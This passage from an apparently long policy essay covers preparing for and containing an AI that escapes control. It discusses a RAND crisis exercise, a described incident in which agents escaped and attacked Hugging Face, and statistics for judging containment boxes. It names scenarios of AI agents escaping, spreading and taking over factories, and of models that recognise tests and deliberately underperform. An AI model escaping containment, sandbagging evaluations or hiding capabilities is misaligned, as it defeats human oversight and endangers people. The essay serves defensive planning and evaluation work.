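He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable way to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation is extremely important. His argument is convincing for the cases he studied, but he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needed long negotiations with other countries. He expects a response that countries had planned together in advance to do better than any of the three. His paper is therefore a strong argument against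 relying on drastic measures to stop an AI after it has spread worldwide, but we can conclude much less from it about an escape that people catch while the AI is still in a few known places.

### A simulated emergency

RAND also tested how American officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played members of a committee of the National Security Council, the body that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

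In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

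The participants struggled most with deciding whom to respond to. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the right response.

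Attribution was faster in the real incident. OpenAI identified its own models as the source four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, but it had the agents' records and was willing to publish what it found. A government that had lost control of a secret military AI might deny everything, and a capable AI might leave false evidence pointing to somebody else.

The participants listed some actions that made sense whoever was responsible: protecting military communications and essential services, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Other researchers recommend similar hardening measures, and governments could prepare them without knowing who will attack next.

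The participants also found that they lacked much of what they needed:

- They had no good way to shut down particular robots, vehicles or industrial systems without shutting down all of them, and no quick way to coordinate with the companies that make them, some of which are foreign.
- The government could not analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, since most of the experts work for private companies.
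- They wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a way to communicate that the AI had not compromised.
- They had no means of attacking the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- They wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI.

Some of them thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

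An exercise like this is poor evidence about what a real AI would do, because its designers decided that the agents would escape, spread and stay silent. It is better evidence about how prepared the government is, because participants with experience of similar jobs asked for basic tools that nobody had prepared, such as a list of vulnerable infrastructure. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half of the exercise.

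### Preparing before an escape

Most of these missing tools would take months or years to build, so governments and companies would have to begin before an emergency. A year before the attack on Hugging Face, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments depend largely on developers to detect trouble, and few outsiders check the developers' tests.

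Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write down who must be told about a warning, rehearse the procedure, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. They also say governments should consider requiring incident reports, protect employees who raise concerns, and track computing resources.

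The July incident supports the advice about escalation. Somebody at OpenAI saw the agents misbehaving in late May, but the leaders of the response in July did not understand how serious it was. A rule requiring staff to report every unauthorised internet connection to one person with the power to stop the tests might have ended the episode six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Such a rule is much easier to put in place than a treaty or a new power grid, though staff would have to follow it even when most alerts turned out to be harmless.

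Even with better procedures, some escapes could go undetected, because nobody monitors every copy of an open model. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and similar tools may not be enough. Preparation is therefore most valuable for the early stage of an escape, when the AI has few copies and people still control most of the machines.

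Governments also need to prepare together, because an AI could spread to another country within hours. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests writing crisis agreements in advance and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until countries bring the agreements into force. International organisations could act sooner. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis procedures to cover a crisis caused by AI.

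China may be willing to take part. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, added "prevent loss of control" to its principles for governing AI in 2025 and called for more agreement on tackling the risk together. The hotline that the White House has begun to arrange with China would be one of the tools that the RAND participants lacked. To use it well, the two governments would have to agree beforehand which incidents require a call, because a company or an army that has just lost control of an AI will be tempted to wait until it knows more.

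## Whether feasibility can be judged in advance

Governments that prepare for an AI's escape, or negotiate a limit on training, have to choose their measures before anyone has seen the AI, because some of the measures will no longer work if they wait. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in 1980. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about the harm it may do to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

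In 1908, for example, manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air. By the 1950s, when a scientist traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust, the city depended on cars.

### How well the dilemma fits AI

AI has partly followed this pattern. A limit on large training runs would have cost little in 2018, when few people used the resulting models, but a government would have had almost no evidence of danger to cite. The evidence is much stronger in 2026, but AI companies now have far more money and customers to lose.

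In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews about forty years of experience and finds that societies have managed many risks well despite Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case, yet it has killed far fewer people than its critics expected. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare meltdown, but the danger was concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules. Engineers could therefore layer safeguards without knowing which ones they would need.

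Large data centres resemble nuclear plants in this respect, but AI as a whole does not. Parson classes it as a weakly defined technology, meaning that one name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule can easily catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence, for example, might cover models already on sale. Parson also finds that new technologies are easier to manage when they do harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant. An AI that worked against its owners would do harm in an unfamiliar way.

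Collingridge expected late control to be expensive and slow, but still possible. Governments eventually made cars much cleaner, for example, but nobody could regulate a superintelligence that had already taken over. He also expected people to learn about a technology's effects by using it, whereas a capable AI might hide what it could do. But hardware is easier to control late than his dilemma implies, because a handful of factories still make nearly all advanced AI chips, long after AI became a mass product.

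He advised relying less on forecasts and preferring reversible decisions. Mistakes should be quick to find and easy to correct. A register of AI chips meets this standard, since a government could close it if it proved unnecessary. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model does not meet it at all. A long halt partly meets it, because developers could start again but could not help people who had died in the meantime.

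### Judging limits on chips and training

People evaluating a limit on chips can study existing factories, sales records and smuggling routes. Ansari's readiness ratings, for example, depend largely on whether anyone has built a working prototype. A government can also test a measure on a small scale by registering the chips in one region and sending inspectors a year later to see how many are missing.

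The United States held something like a trial when a 2023 executive order, since revoked by Trump, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari takes this as evidence that governments can administer such a rule, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies wanted to cheat. Barnett points to a precedent from arms control, the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

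Trials and precedents can help show whether governments could enforce a limit, but not whether the limit is low enough. The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and gives its developer extra duties. Officials can count how many developers comply, but even if all of them did, officials would still not know whether danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, at a tenth of that or at a hundred times as much.

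Ansari notes that the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months while the threshold has stayed the same, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Whether officials should raise or lower the threshold depends on whether they mainly want to limit the paperwork to the leading models or to cover every dangerous one. To choose a number that did both, they would need to know how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

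Several years without a disaster would not settle this either. Parson describes a similar difficulty with particle accelerators, which a few experts feared might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Other experts thought this impossible. Reviewers assessed the risk, the experiments went ahead, and the Earth survived. Parson says this could mean that the reviewers judged the risk well, or that they gambled and were lucky. If no disasters occurred below a compute threshold, that could likewise reflect either good judgment or luck.

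### Verdicts that change the outcome

A worldwide halt works only if several governments want it, and what experts say about its chances can affect whether they do. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains of a "can't do attitude" among people who worry about AI. They had spent about fifteen years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, but tended to dismiss slowing AI down as soon as they thought of an obstacle, and did little to look for ways around it.

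Besides weapons that states have given up, Grace lists valuable civilian technologies that people have held back from pursuing. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any scientists try to clone human beings, and as far as Grace knows, this took no explicit agreement between countries. These examples show that economic value alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable, though neither promised military power as AI does.

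One of Grace's simple games can be used to show how a verdict might make itself true. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1. If either builds it, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one country has built it, that country takes 10 from the other. A country's average result is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
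|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | −1 | −6 |

Each country does best by doing whatever its rival does. Suppose a government thinks its rival will build with probability q. Holding back is then worth −10q on average and building is worth −1 − 5q, so holding back is better only if

−10q > −1 − 5q, which means q < 0.2.

A government that puts the chance of its rival building advanced AI at 10 percent should hold back. But if a respected panel reports that a halt is unlikely to last, and the government raises its estimate to 30 percent, it should build. Its rival should do the same if it has read the report. The halt would then fail as the panel forecast, even if it would probably have lasted without the report.

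Grace admits that the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With these payoffs, a government that trusted its rival to hold back would still build unless the chance of disaster was above 45 percent. But the payoffs make disaster only ten times as bad as the cost of the project, and human extinction would surely be worse than that. If each country lost 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the government would hold back at any risk above about 8 percent.

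Collingridge described a similar loop in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners built power stations because they expected demand for electricity to grow. People then used more electricity because there was plenty of it, so the forecast appeared correct. A government that expects every rival to race could likewise stockpile chips and neglect talks, which would give its rivals a good reason to race.

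RAND's Delphi panel put mandatory rules near the bottom of its ratings, and an official could easily mistake a forecast like that for advice not to propose any. Experts can help avoid this by stating conditions. "China would probably comply if the United States did" is more useful to a negotiator than "a halt is infeasible". Experts should not exaggerate a treaty's chances, since governments would soon stop believing them. Judgements about political will can also go out of date quickly. Grace recalls how much people changed their minds in February 2020, as Covid spread.

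### Judging containment before the AI exists

The strength of a physical barrier does not depend on anyone's opinion of it, so engineers can test it before advanced AI exists. For example, they can measure how well a metal enclosure blocks radio signals, and the measurement will still be correct when the AI inside is much more intelligent. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their safeguards as a hypothesis for engineers to formalise and test, and much of that work can begin with today's equipment.

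Developers can also use today's models to test containment measures for later ones. If a current model gets out of a test environment, a more capable model could presumably use the same gap, so what developers learn from each escape remains useful. They learn much less when a model fails to escape, because a more capable one might find a gap that it missed. Still, if they put off all testing until a superintelligence existed, their first test would be on the system whose escape would be most dangerous.

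The feasibility of containment measures is hard to judge in advance because the AI they are meant to contain does not exist yet. Evaluators can list the known attacks, but they have no way to estimate how many are missing from the list.

More testing does not help much if a model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that if the model adopts a single policy for every test it recognises, all the results depend on that policy. A thousand clean trials may then show only that the model behaves well in tests.

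A favourable verdict can also make people careless. Parson gives the ordinary example of fuel-efficient cars, whose owners drive more and so lose up to a third of the fuel they would have saved. The effect could be larger with AI. Suppose a laboratory with a poor box would run a dangerous model only once, with a 10 percent chance of escape. Evaluators then approve a better box with a 2 percent chance of escape per run, and the laboratory runs the model ten times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

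1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent.

The evaluators were right about the box, but the laboratory's total risk has nearly doubled.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a laboratory tests a box 300 times and the AI never gets out. If the box really failed with probability p in each trial, and the trials were independent, the chance of such a perfect record would be (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1 percent, this is

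0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A higher failure rate would make the record even less likely. The laboratory can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the box fails in at most about 1 percent of trials. Doctors use a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a complication, the upper bound on the risk is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

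A failure rate of 1 percent is high for something that people use often. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in the next 100 trials is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

Even after 300 trials without an escape, a laboratory cannot rule out, at the usual confidence level, a greater than 50% chance of an escape in the next 100.

The figure of 63 percent is close to a worst case and should not be read as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound in further predictions, in an effort to be cautious, can backfire. Suppose instead that before the tests the laboratory considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After 300 clean trials, the chance of at least one escape in the next 100 would be

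1 − 301 ÷ 401 ≈ 25 percent.

That starting point is odd too, since few engineers would build a box they expected to fail half the time. Winkler and colleagues recommend setting the starting point candidly, using all the available information. For a box meant to hold a superintelligence, well-informed people would start from very different beliefs, and 300 trials with a weaker model would do little to bring those beliefs closer.

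To rule out lower failure rates, a laboratory needs far more trials.

| Failure rate per trial | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63 percent |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 percent |

A laboratory could automate 30,000 short tests, but 3 million would be difficult if each took an AI several hours. Kaur concludes that ordinary repeated testing works well for common failures and is nearly useless for very rare ones, which include some of the most catastrophic.

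Attacks by skilled hackers can provide much more evidence per trial than passive testing. In Kaur's example, a red team's attack would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold, which would lower a 50 percent probability to 10 percent. If the unsafe system failed once in 1,000 passive trials and the safe one half as often, it would take roughly 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence. This is a good reason to hire excellent hackers to attack a box, but nobody knows what these success rates would be for a box meant to hold a superintelligence, because the hackers may not think of the attacks it would use.

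### What counts as a trial

A reported failure rate of zero can mean several things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model 30 attempts at each, while in a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the task. Because these counts measure different things, the results of putting them into the rule of three can't be compared directly. If a developer gives only a percentage, readers can't tell whether "0%" means no failures or a small number rounded down.

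Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters a great deal for containment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first reached the internet weeks earlier, and a tester who checked only for obvious damage could have recorded containment as successful during those weeks.

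How much a clean record shows also depends on whether the AI keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Complete successes are rare, so developers often divide a dangerous task into steps and test the AI from the beginning of each one. Suppose an escape takes four steps, and the AI fails all ten of its tries at each. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many more tries the AI could have while the chance of a complete escape stays at or below 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. It could have at least 169 tries at single steps if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

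The gap is so large because an AI that loses its progress after a failure has to succeed four times in a row. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance at each step and makes 100 tries. If it goes back to the start after every failure, its chance of escaping is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 1.8 percent. A laboratory can therefore make its box much safer by changing the passwords, wiping the machine and clearing the AI's memory after every failed attempt.

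### When the next model is more capable

All these calculations assume that later trials resemble the earlier ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their tests do not check this assumption, and a more capable AI would violate it. Suppose the old model's true escape rate was 1 percent and a new model is ten times as likely to escape. The chance of at least one escape in 100 trials then rises from 63 percent to more than 99.99 percent. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the old model's 300 trials without an escape.

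Developers could learn something about that factor by testing a series of models in a deliberately weak box. If three successive models escaped in 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 percent of trials, developers could reasonably expect the next to escape in about 6 percent. If none of the three escaped from a strong box, there would be no trend to extrapolate. The weak box would have to be inside a stronger one, and the method would work only for models that did not recognise the test. The trend could also fail suddenly if a new model discovered a kind of attack that earlier models could not use. Even so, for at least the next model or two, the trend would be better evidence than a long record of no escapes.

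### What an evaluation should state

A minister who hears that a measure is "feasible" needs to know how capable an AI the evaluators had in mind, how long they expect the measure to work, how often it may fail, and how much harm would result from wrongly judging it feasible or infeasible. The entries below are examples of how evaluators might answer.

| What to state | Ban on large training runs | Sealed test environment |
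|---|---|---|
| Capability assumed | No dangerous model can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP | The AI is no better at hacking than the best human teams |
| Duration | Three years | One month of tests |
| Tolerated failure rate | A 10 percent chance a year of missing a banned run | A 1 in 10,000 chance of escape during the month |
| Cost of wrongly trusting it | Someone trains a dangerous model in secret | The AI escapes |
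| Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Governments lose time they could have gained | Researchers lose a safe way to study the AI |

Many disputes about containment would be smaller if both sides specified how capable a system they mean. Yampolskiy focuses on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, while Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems near human level, so they can both be right. Duration also matters because risk accumulates. Even if algorithms stopped improving, a 10 percent chance each year of missing a banned training run would become 27 percent over three years and 88 percent over twenty.

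The costs of error determine how confident a government needs to be. Let F be the cost of adopting a measure that fails, and N the cost of rejecting one that would have worked. If p is the chance that it works, adopting it is the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + N).

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a superintelligence in a box, and an escape would be 100 times as bad as refusing to use a box that would have held. The laboratory should go ahead only if it is more than 99 percent sure the box will hold. For a chip register, losing the chance to enforce a later treaty might be 20 times as bad as wasting the money, so a government should set one up if it has more than about a 5 percent chance of working. Evaluators who gave each measure a 50 percent chance of working should therefore recommend the register and reject the plan to run the superintelligence. A failed register would do this little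 harm only if governments didn't treat it as their only protection.

These judgements also need to be revisited when circumstances change. Parson argues that when governments impose controls without much knowledge, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. Evaluators can help by stating in advance which events would invalidate their judgement. For a compute threshold, one such event would be the discovery of a training method that needs a tenth of the computation. For a box, it would be the arrival of a more capable model, after which the laboratory would have to restart its count of clean trials.
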